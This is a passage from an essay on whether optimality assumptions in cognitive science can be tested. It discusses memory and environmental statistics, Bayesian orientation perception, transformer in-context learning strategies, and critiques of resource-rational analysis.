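A later proposal would remove some of this slack. *A More Rational Theory of Memory?* combines counts from Twitter and Reddit with a rule for optimal retrieval, the reciprocal square-root law, to predict how fast people will recognise an item before anyone runs the experiment. One way to derive such a law is to assume that memory divides a fixed amount of effort among its items and that retrieval time is inversely proportional to the effort spent on an item. Average retrieval time is then lowest when each item's time is proportional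 to $1/\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the probability that the item is needed, so an item needed four times as often should take half as long to retrieve.

The larger counts from Twitter and Reddit broadly confirmed the effects of repetition, delay and spacing, but showed that the 1991 account was too coarse. None of the existing mathematical models of memory that researchers tried predicted the detailed patterns well. A model that added the span of time over which an item had occurred did better. It also predicted human memory better, which is some evidence that the improvement came from the environment and not just from the extra variable.

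Anderson and Schooler believed that memory has its shape because the environment has a similar one, but they conceded that the resemblance could be an accident. Their sources of data on the environment also depend partly on people's memory. Anderson would have received more mail from people he remembered to write to, and editors choose headline words that they expect readers to recognise.

### Orientations in photographs

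Vision allows a more direct comparison because a camera can record what there is to see. Girshick, Landy and Simoncelli (2011) asked in *Cardinal rules* whether people judge the orientation of lines as if they knew which orientations are common.

Their experiment relied on the fact that expectations matter more when the evidence is poor. If someone's measurement of an angle has a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the angle $\theta$ occurs with probability density $p(\theta)$, the best estimate is shifted from the measurement by roughly

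$$\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{d\theta}\ln p(\theta)$$

towards the more common angles. Suppose $\ln p$ rises by 0.02 per degree. A clear pattern with $\sigma = 2°$ then shifts by 0.08°, and a noisy one with $\sigma = 8°$ by 1.28°. If both patterns are equally noisy, the shifts cancel when someone compares them. If one is noisier, the comparison reveals the difference, and from this difference the experimenter can work out the slope of $\ln p$ and so reconstruct $p$.

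Girshick and colleagues reconstructed a distribution for each participant in this way. Every distribution peaked near horizontal and vertical, although individuals differed. According to the review *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)*, the reconstructed distributions matched the orientations that the team measured in a collection of photographs.

The argument depends on the photographs because the curve alone can fit many patterns of error. An earlier supplement by Girshick and colleagues describes building it from six adjustable segments. The distribution in the photographs can't be adjusted to fit the participants, so it could have conflicted with their errors. If it had been flat or had peaked on the diagonals, those errors would have looked like a failure to adapt to the scenes in the photographs.

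The same method is harder to apply to other qualities. People tend to see uncertain motion as slower than it is, as they would if slow speeds were common. But the speeds that reach the eye depend on how people move their bodies, heads and eyes, as well as on the scene. Measurements of these speeds alone therefore include some of the behaviour that needs explaining.

### A relation that holds in any environment

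In *Lawful relation between perceptual bias and discriminability*, Wei and Stocker (2017) avoid the need to measure the environment by relating two measurements of the same person. The *discrimination threshold* is the smallest difference between two stimuli that the person can reliably detect, and the *perceptual bias* is the average error in what they perceive. In their theory, the brain encodes stimuli efficiently and decodes them by Bayes' rule, using the same distribution of stimuli for both.

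The outline below assumes that the noise is small. *Fisher information*, $J(\theta)$, measures how precisely the brain's response identifies a stimulus $\theta$, and the noise at that stimulus has a standard deviation of $\sigma(\theta) = 1/\sqrt{J(\theta)}$. The machine has a limited amount of precision to share out, so $\int \sqrt{J(\theta)}\,d\theta = B$ for some fixed $B$. The information that the response carries about the stimulus is, apart from a constant,

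$$\int p(\theta)\,\ln\sqrt{J(\theta)}\;d\theta$$

This is largest when $\sqrt{J(\theta)} = B\,p(\theta)$. An efficient brain therefore encodes the most common stimuli most precisely. Its noise is inversely proportional to how common a stimulus is, and thresholds are proportional to the noise.

Thresholds alone rule out nothing if the observer can choose the environment. Whatever curve of thresholds a person shows, they are efficient for a world in which each stimulus is common in proportion to $1/\text{threshold}$. The bias supplies the missing test. If we stretch the scale of stimuli so that all of them are equally common, the noise becomes the same everywhere. A decoder that minimises the average squared error takes an average over all the stimuli that might have caused the response. Converting back to the original scale stretches the rare stimuli more than the common ones, so this average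 leans towards the rare side. For small noise the bias works out as

$$b(\theta) = \frac{1}{2B^2}\,\frac{d}{d\theta}\left(\frac{1}{p(\theta)^2}\right) = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{d}{d\theta}\,\sigma(\theta)^2$$

The distribution $p$ no longer appears in the last expression, much as the unknown costs cancelled when Caplin and Dean added up payoffs round a cycle of tasks. Suppose a person's noise has a standard deviation of 3° for lines tilted 10° from vertical, and of 4° for lines tilted 20°. The variance rises from 9 to 16 over 10 degrees, a slope of 0.7, so lines between the two should look about 0.35° further from vertical than they are. There should be no bias where the threshold is at its lowest or highest, so a person whose bias was largest at those points would refute the theory whatever the environment.

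Wei and Stocker found support for the relation in a wide range of published measurements, including some in which the surroundings of a stimulus change how people see it. But the relation rules out less than it seems to, because the factor of ½ depends on what the decoder is trying to minimise. If the decoder reports the most probable stimulus instead of an average, the same calculation gives −¼, and lines should look closer to vertical than they are. A researcher who doesn't know which kind of error the decoder minimises can predict only that the bias is proportional to the slope, in one direction or the other.

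Morais and Pillow, in *Power-law efficient neural codes provide general link between perceptual bias and discriminability*, show that the relation also follows from a much larger family of codes, not just the most informative one. If $J$ is proportional to $p^r$ for any positive $r$, the calculation above gives a factor of $1 - 1/r$ in place of ½. The most informative code has $r = 2$. With $r = 1$ there is no bias, and with a smaller $r$ the bias reverses. Evidence for a proportional relation therefore supports a match between encoding and decoding, but doesn't show that the encoding is the best possible.

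The relation doesn't cover every pattern in the orientation experiment. Girshick and colleagues made some patterns uncertain by mixing the orientations of their elements, and people saw these patterns as closer to horizontal and vertical, not further away. The derivation assumes that the noise arises in the brain, where the code can control it. In these patterns the noise is in the picture and is about the same at every orientation, so the variance has almost no slope and the relation predicts almost no bias. The formula in the last section on photographs applies instead, and it again requires $p$.

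*The tilt illusion arises from an efficient reallocation of neural coding resources* (2025) compares inferred distributions of orientations with those in photographs. If the code is the most informative one, the distribution $p$ that a brain is adapted to is proportional to $\sqrt{J}$, so an experimenter can infer it from the brain's precision. The paper does this once using people's judgements and once using brain measurements. Both gave similar patterns, with the greatest precision for horizontal and vertical orientations, which are also the most common in photographs of both natural and human-made scenes.

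### Networks trained on a known distribution

Researchers don't have to measure an environment they made themselves. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, on data whose distribution they had specified. They studied *in-context learning*, in which a network adapts to a task from examples in its input while its internal settings stay fixed.

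In one of their three settings, each task was an urn with balls of several types. The researchers drew $D$ urns at random from all possible mixtures, and each training sequence was a series of balls from one of these urns. The network had to predict the next ball. In another setting, the network had to infer a noisy linear rule from examples of inputs and outputs, and in the third, label an item that resembled one earlier in the sequence.

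Two strategies are natural in each setting. A *memorising* strategy treats the sequence as coming from one of the $D$ tasks seen in training, and a *generalising* strategy treats it as possibly coming from any task of that kind. Suppose training used two urns of red and blue balls, one 90 per cent red and the other 20 per cent red. If five of the first ten balls are red, the memorising strategy assigns a high probability to the second urn and gives a 24 per cent chance that the next ball is red. The generalising strategy gives 50 per cent. The memorising strategy is better on the training urns but worse on a new one.

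Networks trained on many tasks behaved like the generalising strategy, and those trained on few tasks behaved like the memorising one. With an intermediate number, they generalised first and memorised later. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between a strategy's loss and its complexity. After $N$ training steps, the log odds in favour of memorising are

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \ln 2\,\big(K_M^\beta - K_G^\beta\big)$$

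Here $\Delta L$ is the amount by which memorising lowers the loss, and $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the complexities of the two strategies. Since Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed, the researchers estimated it by compressing the code and data that each strategy needs. The network's prediction is a weighted average of the two strategies' predictions, with weight $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$ on memorising. Early in training the complexity term dominates, so generalising gets more weight because it is simpler. As $N$ grows, the loss term overtakes the complexity term.

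The formula has three free parameters, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted them to the networks' predictions under some combinations of $N$ and $D$, then tested the formula on others. Across 72 variations in the networks and tasks, it accounted on average for 97 per cent of the variation in predictions in the linear setting. In the urn setting the average rank correlation was 0.97, and in the labelling setting the formula agreed with the networks 92 per cent of the time. The formula also predicts that the time before memorising takes over grows faster than in proportion to $\Delta K/\Delta L$, where $\Delta K$ is the whole complexity term. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, for example, doubling this ratio would quadruple the time. The researchers found this pattern as they added tasks, though the two longest runs departed from the curve.

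Because the environment was known, the remaining uncertainty was about the machine. Earlier research supports both assumptions about it, that networks favour simple solutions and that their loss falls as a power function of training, but the strength of each is fitted to the behaviour that the formula explains. The best-fitting value of $\beta$, for instance, is lower for wider networks. The formula is still less flexible than Caplin, Martin and Marx's account of their X-ray network, which allowed any cost of learning that fitted, because three numbers can't reproduce an arbitrary pattern of predictions over many combinations of $N$ and $D$.

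The list of possible strategies is a further assumption. Wurgaft and colleagues note that their settings largely involve only two. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a transformer that could solve its task using either its input or what it had stored in training, and that eventually settled on an unexpected combination of both. A formula that averages the two pure strategies may not describe such a network.

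### Which environment counts

Even when researchers write the task distribution themselves, the environment could be either the $D$ tasks that the network saw or the distribution the researchers drew them from. Some earlier papers called the generalising strategy non-Bayesian because it isn't optimal for the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that one should ask "under what assumptions" the behaviour is Bayesian. That is reasonable, but an observer who picks the assumptions after seeing which strategy appears can call either strategy optimal.

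People have more candidate environments because they may have adapted to their ancestors' conditions, their own lifetime or the experiment itself, as Lewis and colleagues noted. Whether forgetting looks optimal depends on which environment is chosen. Ebbinghaus knew that he would need every list again, so a memory adapted only to his experiment would have kept them all. His forgetting looks optimal only if his memory was adapted to a world in which most things that go unused for a month stay unused.

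Human memory evolved before there were newspapers, so headlines can't have shaped it. Schooler, Silva and Rhine (2000) take up this problem in *Does Human Memory Reflect the Environment of Early Hominids?*, and *Reflections of the social environment in chimpanzee memory* extends the analysis to the social life of chimpanzees. If recurrence has the same form in forests and in newspapers, the choice between them matters less. The form is similar in speech, mail and headlines, which is encouraging, but all three come from modern people. Newspapers have also changed over time. In *How does modern life affect memory retrieval*, Cao, Afrasiabi and Austerweil (2020) found that between 1919 and 2019 common words in *New York Times* headlines became more likely to recur and uncommon words less likely, although the overall rate stayed fairly constant.

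Experiments that change the environment can separate the effects of an animal's lifetime from those of its ancestry. *Edge structure influences infants' and toddlers' engagement with natural scenes* describes classic studies of kittens raised seeing only horizontal or only vertical lines. They behaved as if blind to the other orientation, and their visual cells favoured the one they knew. Their ancestors had seen both, so evolution alone hadn't fixed the distribution they were adapted to. The bias persisted after years of normal vision, so their recent surroundings couldn't explain it either. Predicting the behaviour of one of these cats as an adult would require knowing what it saw in its first months.

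Nobody can run this experiment on people. Horizontal and vertical lines are already over-represented in what babies see at three weeks old, so a preference for them could be learned early or inherited. The observer doesn't have to choose between candidate environments that agree, as they do here. If they disagree, the dominance theorem still lets the observer reject some programs, provided the list of candidate environments was settled before the observer saw the behaviour.

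The observer also has to decide how finely to describe the environment. Anderson and Schooler's counts treat two words alike if they have the same history of use. Their later *Recency and Context* estimates the odds of needing a memory from both its past use and how closely the present situation resembles those in which it was useful before. By that standard, a memory system that ignored context would be worse than one that used it, which the first counts alone couldn't show.

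Vision raises the same question. A single distribution of speeds for the whole eye would favour slow motion everywhere, but when someone walks forward, the edges of their view stream outwards. Separate distributions for the centre and the edges would make different errors optimal in each place. Such refinements are legitimate if someone measures the finer distributions, which could in principle be done with a camera on a walker's head. Without a measurement, an observer could explain any odd error by dividing the environment more finely until that error became optimal. Having to count cases limits how fine the division can be, because finer categories contain fewer cases, and an estimate based on one or two cases would fit almost any behaviour.

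## Is an optimality assumption that no data could refute still useful?

Researchers can rarely measure both the machine and the environment before they begin. Many psychologists therefore assume that people make the best use of whatever machine they have, and infer what that machine is like from the predictions that fail. No data can then refute the assumption, because they treat every failed prediction as evidence about the machine. The assumption is useful only if what they infer about the machine is true.

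### Revising the constraints until the model fits

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, turn this approach into a procedure. They build on John Anderson's *rational analysis*, in which a researcher specifies a goal and an environment, assumes as little as possible about the limits of the mind, and derives the best behaviour. Lieder and Griffiths bring the limits in. The researcher describes the problem that some mental ability solves, posits the operations that the mind can use and what each one costs, and finds the algorithm with the best balance of accuracy and cost. For a single decision this is

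$$h^* = \text{argmax}_{h \in \mathcal{H}_B} \Big( E[\,u(\text{result of } h)\,] - E[\,\text{cost of running } h\,] \Big)$$

where $\mathcal{H}_B$ contains the procedures that the brain $B$ can carry out. A procedure is a program in the sense of bounded optimality. It has a cost because time and effort spent on one decision are not available for the next.

The researcher then compares the algorithm's behaviour with people's. If they differ noticeably, the researcher revises the problem or the assumed limits, derives a new algorithm and compares again. The cycle ends when the predictions are accurate enough, or when the model includes all the relevant limits in a sensible form. A researcher who has made reasonable attempts to get the limits right may therefore stop while people still do worse than the model. Lieder and Griffiths don't say how many attempts are reasonable.

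One of their cases is *anchoring*, people's tendency to keep numerical estimates too close to their first guess. Psychologists had usually taken it as a sign that people think too little. In the resource-rational account, the mind repeatedly proposes a change to its current guess and accepts or rejects it at random, with probabilities that would eventually make the guesses settle on the best estimate. Each proposal takes time, so the best program stops early, while the guess still leans towards its starting point.

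A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Someone has to estimate the boiling point of water at the top of Everest, which is about 70 °C. They start from 100 °C, and each adjustment halves the remaining error. They lose 1 point for each degree of error and 2 points for the effort of each adjustment. The first three adjustments save 15, 7.5 and 3.75 points. A fourth would save only 1.875 points, less than the 2 points lost by making it, so the best program stops after three and answers 73.75 °C.

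By the same arithmetic, any answer along the way is optimal for some adjustment cost. Stopping at 85 °C is optimal if an adjustment costs between 7.5 and 15 points, and never adjusting is optimal if it costs more than 15. But a researcher who chooses a cost to fit one answer must use the same cost in other cases. If three adjustments, which give 73.75 °C, were optimal, each must cost between 1.875 and 3.75 points. If every degree of error then costs 4 points, the best program for any adjustment cost in that range makes exactly five adjustments and answers about 71 °C. If someone still answered 73.75 °C, no fixed adjustment cost would make both answers optimal.

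Experiments published in 2005 and 2006 found that paying people for accuracy reduced anchoring when they had come up with the starting guess themselves, but not when the experimenter had supplied it. The halving model can't explain this difference, but the philosopher Brendan Fleig-Goldstein reports in *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science* (2026) that the full sampling model reproduces it. This is better evidence for the sampling model than a fit to a single bias, although researchers built the model several years after the findings were published.

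In another case, one button wins on a random 70 per cent of trials and a second button wins on the other 30 per cent. People tend to press each button about as often as it wins, which gets them 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58 per cent of the prizes. Always pressing the better button would get them 70 per cent. Someone who imagined a single trial before each choice, and pressed whichever button won in it, would behave the same way people do.

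Lieder and Griffiths cite a derivation showing that imagining one trial is best if acting takes at most three times as long as imagining. Suppose a press takes 2 seconds and an imagined trial takes 1. Choosing on one imagined trial wins 0.58 prizes every 3 seconds, or about 0.19 a second. Choosing on the majority of three wins 0.61 prizes every 5 seconds, or about 0.12 a second. The theory also implies that people should imagine more trials when more is at stake, and studies have found that people choose the better button more often as the prizes grow.

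The result depends heavily on which operations the theorist allows. A person who could remember which button was better would need no imagined trials and would win 0.7 prizes every 2 seconds. Matching is optimal only for a machine that has to work out the answer again each time, and the theorist has to give a reason to think people have such a machine.

### What a good fit is evidence for

The psychologist Dobromir Rahnev objected that the procedure is too flexible to show that people are rational. He argued that in most laboratory tasks it isn't hard to find limits that make behaviour look close to optimal, whether or not those limits exist. For example, people give too little weight to probabilities that an experimenter states outright. They may be deciding optimally with a distorted idea of the probabilities, or deciding badly with a less distorted one. A researcher who is free to choose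 the distortion can always explain the behaviour as optimal.

The stopping rule makes this worse, because the search continues until a set of constraints fits well. Suppose some behaviour isn't optimal at all, and each new set of constraints has a one in five chance of fitting it well enough by luck. The chance of finding a fit within five attempts is $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67 per cent, and within ten it is 89 per cent.

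Rahnev concluded that a claim about human rationality needs a model with every limit specified beforehand and no free parameters, and he noted that very few papers test such a model. He still thought the method useful. For example, measuring how fast a runner's muscles tire helps us understand her pace over a kilometre, even though that pace is probably not the best one.

Several sets of limits may also fit the same behaviour. In a commentary printed with the article, Adam Sanborn and colleagues give the example of errors people make when judging how likely combinations of events are. One theory is that people average the separate probabilities, which is robust when their information is noisy. Another uses the mathematics of quantum theory, on the grounds that this saves on mental representation. Sanborn and colleagues prefer a third, in which people judge from a few imagined cases to save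 time. People are resource-rational under all three theories, but the scarce resource differs, so the assumption of optimality can't decide between them. Experiments for which the theories give different predictions might do so.

Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs would restrict the choice of limits from the outset by explaining every mental ability with the same kind of limit, on how much information it can carry. This would rule out more than a free choice of limits does. But Sanborn and colleagues make a similar case for sampling, and a researcher needs evidence about the mind to choose between the two proposals.

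The computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus were harsher. They wrote that the claim is meaningless in the limit, since "whatever the brain does is constrained by whatever the architecture is". They also thought that more specific versions were wrong, pointing out that hundreds of people have died taking selfies and that parachutists have forgotten to pull their ripcords. They argued that the usual limits on memory can't be fixed features of the brain, because memory tricks let ordinary people exceed them. Nor, they argued, does scarce memory explain why people recognise hundreds of faces from school but forget where they parked three hours ago.

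Herbert Simon made a different complaint in 1991, in a reply to Anderson's rational analysis. Psychologists, he wrote, want to know how people learn, rather than how some hypothetical or optimal process would learn. On this view, finding the optimal process is an unnecessary step, even if people turn out to learn in nearly the same way.

Lieder and Griffiths replied to the commentaries that they had never set out to prove people rational. They use the assumption of optimality to search through an endless number of possible mechanisms, and its successes show only that it is useful. They accepted that people may be far from rational in some situations. They answered the examples of fatal mistakes by arguing that making the best trade-off between thought and speed every time would require an even harder calculation about how long to think. A mechanism that does best on average, over all the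 situations a person may meet, will therefore sometimes be too hasty, and a few accidents can't refute the claim that people have such a mechanism.

This reply is right about single accidents, but it makes the claim much harder to test. Nobody has a record of all the situations a person may meet, so however many accidents a critic collects, defenders can answer that they are too few. The reply also only partly fits the original article, where Lieder and Griffiths describe people's ways of deciding as surprisingly resource-rational. That is a claim about people, and Rahnev's objection applies to it.

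Lieder and Griffiths have a better answer to the charge of meaninglessness. They write that behaviour is resource-rational only if it is optimal under the limits that people actually have. Processing speed, memory capacity and the firing rates of neurons are measurable, so they want researchers to measure the limits separately wherever possible (see the section on identifying the machine). Where researchers have to estimate a limit from the behaviour, Lieder and Griffiths want them to judge the model by how well it predicts other phenomena. They concede that such measurements remain difficult, and that the models are therefore hard to refute in practice.

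Once a researcher has fixed the operations and their costs, people can fall short of the optimum. In one set of planning problems, people achieved about 86 per cent of the best possible trade-off between good decisions and time, and their steps matched the best strategy about 55 per cent of the time. The optimum is a standard for measuring performance here, and the figures could have been higher or lower.

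### Looking for the cause of a discrepancy

Fleig-Goldstein defends the search for optimal models with an argument that also answers Simon. When two students give the same answer in an exam, a wrong answer suggests copying far more than a right one does. Very different algorithms can likewise reach the same correct result, so a model's match with people where they do well is little evidence of how they do it. Their mistakes are more informative, but researchers can't recognise a mistake without knowing the best answer. The optimal model, though hypothetical, is therefore a baseline for finding the process that people use.

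He compares this approach to the study of gravity. Astronomers found that Uranus strayed from the orbit they had calculated from Newton's law. They kept the law and looked for a cause of the discrepancy, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They included each such discovery in the next calculation, which then revealed smaller discrepancies. Psychologists could likewise treat optimality as exactly true for the time being and look for a limit behind each departure from it.

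Anderson's main example is categorisation. Someone who has met various insects, some of which sting, wants to know whether a new one will. Anderson argued that the ideal method is to consider every way of grouping the insects, use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each grouping, and predict from all of them together. There are about a million ways to divide 20 insects into a stinging group and a harmless one, and each further insect doubles the number. Since nobody could do this, Anderson supposed that people commit to the likeliest grouping after each insect and consider only ways to extend it.

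Adam Sanborn, Thomas Griffiths and Danielle Navarro thought this shortcut arbitrary, and compared it with others. They used a *particle filter*, which keeps a fixed number of groupings, called particles, chosen at random in proportion to their probability. The filter came fairly close to the ideal with 100 particles, but matched people best with only one. It also reproduced two ways in which people depart from the ideal. Their answers depend on the order in which they see the objects, and if the ideal calculation gives a grouping a probability of 10 per cent, about 10 per cent of people choose it.

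In simulations that ignored the cost of computing, Thomas Icard found that a filter with ten particles did better than one with fewer, so a single particle can be optimal only if computing has a cost. But the gain was small. Keeping two particles instead of one would be worthwhile only if the extra time, memory and energy cost less than 1 to 2 per cent of the difference in payoff between a right and a wrong prediction. So if a right prediction earns a dollar more than a wrong one, people who keep one particle are optimal only if a second would cost them more than a cent or two.

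Icard found another discrepancy. Anderson's method, which always keeps the most likely grouping, did slightly better than one particle picked at random. Icard suggested that the brain's computations are noisy, so removing the randomness would take extra energy. People would then be right to leave it in unless removing it took less than 2 to 3 per cent of a unit.

These bounds are modest and exact, and researchers can use them to decide what to measure. They are not yet evidence that people are optimal, because Icard derived them by assuming optimality. The same results would appear if a second particle took no extra effort to use and people failed to use it. His argument from noise in the brain is stronger because it rests on separate research.

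The history of astronomy also shows that a discrepancy can be attributed to the wrong cause. Urbain Le Verrier, who had predicted the position of Neptune, later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit by another unseen planet, which nobody ever found. The oddity came from an error in Newton's law of gravity, which Einstein's theory corrected in 1915. Both of the planets Le Verrier proposed would have explained a discrepancy, and astronomers could learn which one existed only by looking through telescopes. Fleig-Goldstein acknowledges that many causes can usually explain the same discrepancy, and his list of possible causes includes the failure of optimality itself.

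### Optimal by definition

In *A Topological Learning Theoretic Justification for Bounded Rational Analysis*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) rules out that last possibility by counting as a constraint any psychological factor that impairs an agent's performance in a given task and environment. Every agent is then doing its best relative to its constraints, so every agent is resource-rational by definition. This concedes that the assumption is empty, but he considers this an advantage. When a researcher derives a model from a premise that can't be false, only the other premises, which say what the constraints are, can be wrong.

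He compares agents by these constraints. One agent is more rational than another if its constraints are a proper subset of the other's. An agent with limited memory is more rational than one with the same limit on memory and a limited supply of energy as well. But an agent limited only in memory and an agent limited only in energy are not comparable. His example adds four constraints one at a time:

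| Constraint added | What the agent can't do |
|---|---|
| Bounded perception | See every relevant fact, so it has to infer some |
| Finite memory | Apply Bayes' rule exactly to complex problems |
| Costly sampling | Draw as many samples as its memory would allow |
| Poor allocation of sampling | Use as many samples as its energy would allow |

The argument about evidence uses a distinction from learning theory, the mathematical study of which questions data can settle. A claim is *verifiable* if data would eventually prove it when it is true, and *refutable* if data would eventually disprove it when it is false. "Some ravens are not black" is verifiable because one white raven would prove it, and "All ravens are black" is refutable because the same raven would disprove it.

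Many scientific claims are neither verifiable nor refutable, but combine a verifiable claim with a refutable one. Take the claim that a curve is a parabola, a polynomial of degree exactly two. If it is true, precise enough measurements will eventually rule out every straight line, which verifies that the degree is at least two. The claim that the degree is at most two is refutable, because measurements of a cubic curve would eventually rule out every parabola. So if the full claim is true, the data will eventually verify the first part and leave only the refutable part open.

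The claim "this agent is subject to exactly these constraints" has the same structure. It means that the agent has these constraints and no others. If the agent's memory is finite, a hard enough problem will eventually expose the limit. After that, only the "no others" part remains to be tested, and a shortfall that the listed constraints don't explain would refute it.

This gives researchers a reason to begin with the fewest constraints. If they assume costly sampling before any data show it, and the constraint doesn't exist, they can either hold a false belief forever or drop it after enough data show no sign of the constraint. But researchers who are prepared to drop the constraint may do so when it is real and its effects appear only in later data. They would then have to return to the true answer they had abandoned. A researcher who adds a constraint only when the data require it never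 abandons the true answer after reaching it.

That guarantee applies in the long run, with no limit on how long that is, and it doesn't imply that the model with the fewest constraints is probably true today. It also requires that collecting one set of data never prevents researchers from collecting another, but a person who has memorised a list can't go back and learn it under different conditions. Fleig-Goldstein's remedy is to test different people under different conditions, which works to the extent that they share the same psychological structure. It may not work well for costs of attention, since Dean and Neligh's participants differed widely.

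### Conditions and deficits

If a constraint were just another name for a mistake, "exactly these constraints" would mean "exactly these mistakes", and the theory would explain nothing. Fleig-Goldstein sees this danger and says that a constraint is the conditions in the task and environment under which a deficit occurs, such as having to recall lists longer than a certain length, and never the deficit itself. He also wants these conditions to reflect some fact about the agent's internal workings, even if only roughly.

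If the agent with the two-light box earns a point for each press on green, the function $f$ from the six-row table loses points only because it waits when the first light is green. It is therefore optimal for an agent that can't press when the first light is green, and this constraint does name a condition. The light is green in three of the six rows, so there are eight possible combinations of missed points. Each of the 64 functions is optimal under some list of such constraints, and each list fits eight functions. The claim that the agent is resource-rational therefore excludes no functions by itself, but adding that this is its only constraint excludes 56.

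But someone who said only "it misses the first green and no other" would exclude the same 56. A constraint this narrow only records where one mistake happened. A broader constraint, such as "this person can't recall more than seven digits", covers millions of lists that nobody has tested, and a single success with an eighth digit would count against it. The content comes from the breadth of the condition, and Fleig-Goldstein's definition doesn't set a minimum breadth. It therefore faces the same difficulty that arose when researchers could divide the environment ever more finely.

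Fleig-Goldstein maintains that the discovery of a constraint is never shown to have been mistaken, because the constraint belongs to a particular task and environment. The student who learned to repeat 79 digits seems to be a counterexample, since his limit of seven disappeared. Fleig-Goldstein could reply that the limit was real for a beginner and still is. That reply saves the principle, but researchers then have to know how the limit changes with practice before they can use it to predict anything.

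The last row of his table is more troubling. An agent that draws too few samples for the energy it has is using adequate resources badly, which is what a claim of bounded optimality was supposed to deny. A person with room for twelve digits who stops at seven is not bounded-optimal, though a person with room for only seven is. Under Fleig-Goldstein's definition both are resource-rational, and they differ only in their constraints. No information is lost if a researcher records that difference, but readers should not take "resource-rational" in this sense as praise.

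His argument also assumes that researchers can tell when performance falls short. To refute "finite memory and no other constraint", they have to know the best that an agent with that memory could do. Nobody knows this for chess on a small computer, and researchers can only approximate it for categorisation. If they set the optimum too low, they will overlook a constraint, and if they have mistaken the agent's goal, they will report a constraint that doesn't exist. In *Closing the Loop*, Fleig-Goldstein lists errors about the ideal solution and the utility function among possible sources of a discrepancy.

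### When constraints are not nested

Fleig-Goldstein accepts that his ordering gives no reason to prefer limited memory to limited energy as an explanation, or the reverse. He thinks this is appropriate, since few scientific questions have a natural order of simplicity.

Hypotheses about an agent's constraints aren't always nested, and how much harm this does depends on whether the constraints affect behavior differently. Suppose that a limit on memory shows up only with long lists, and a limit on energy only late in a session. Neither hypothesis contains the other, but each contains the hypothesis of no constraint and lies within the hypothesis of both constraints. A researcher can still start with no constraints and add whichever the data support.

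If either of two limits could cause the same failure, we can conclude only that the agent has one or the other. Someone who stops at the seventh digit may have run out of space or of effort. Preferring the explanation with fewer constraints doesn't help, because each adds one. The same problem arises for the three theories of probability judgement, and for whether Icard's second particle is demanding to use or easy but neglected. Paying people for accuracy might separate effort from space, since it can make effort worthwhile but can't create space. Without an experiment like this, researchers may never be able to choose between the two explanations.

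### Predictions beyond the misfit

Fleig-Goldstein says that a constraint added to explain one discrepancy should also improve predictions elsewhere, so that researchers don't invent constraints as needed. He admits that doing this for categorisation remains a challenge for future research. One way to try would be to raise the stakes. By Icard's bounds, if a right prediction were worth $100 instead of $1, a second particle would be worth $1 to $2 instead of a cent or two. If people still kept only one particle, the estimated cost of a second would have to be higher than that. If they switched to two, the cost would also have an upper bound, and the researcher could predict at what stakes people would switch in another task with equally demanding groupings. Without an upper bound, a researcher can keep raising the estimated cost, and only a comparison like Caplin and Dean's, in which accuracy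 falls as the prize rises, would count against the account.

Lieder and Griffiths give a better example of a successful prediction. Participants chose between several bets whose payoffs were hidden, and could uncover each payoff by clicking on it. The researchers specified the problem and the cost of gathering information, and a computer searched for the best strategy. When stakes were low and one outcome was much more likely than the rest, the search found a strategy that psychologists had not described. Someone using it checks only what each bet pays in the most likely outcome, and takes the first bet that pays enough. A later experiment found that people do use this strategy, and specifically in the kind of problem for which it is optimal.
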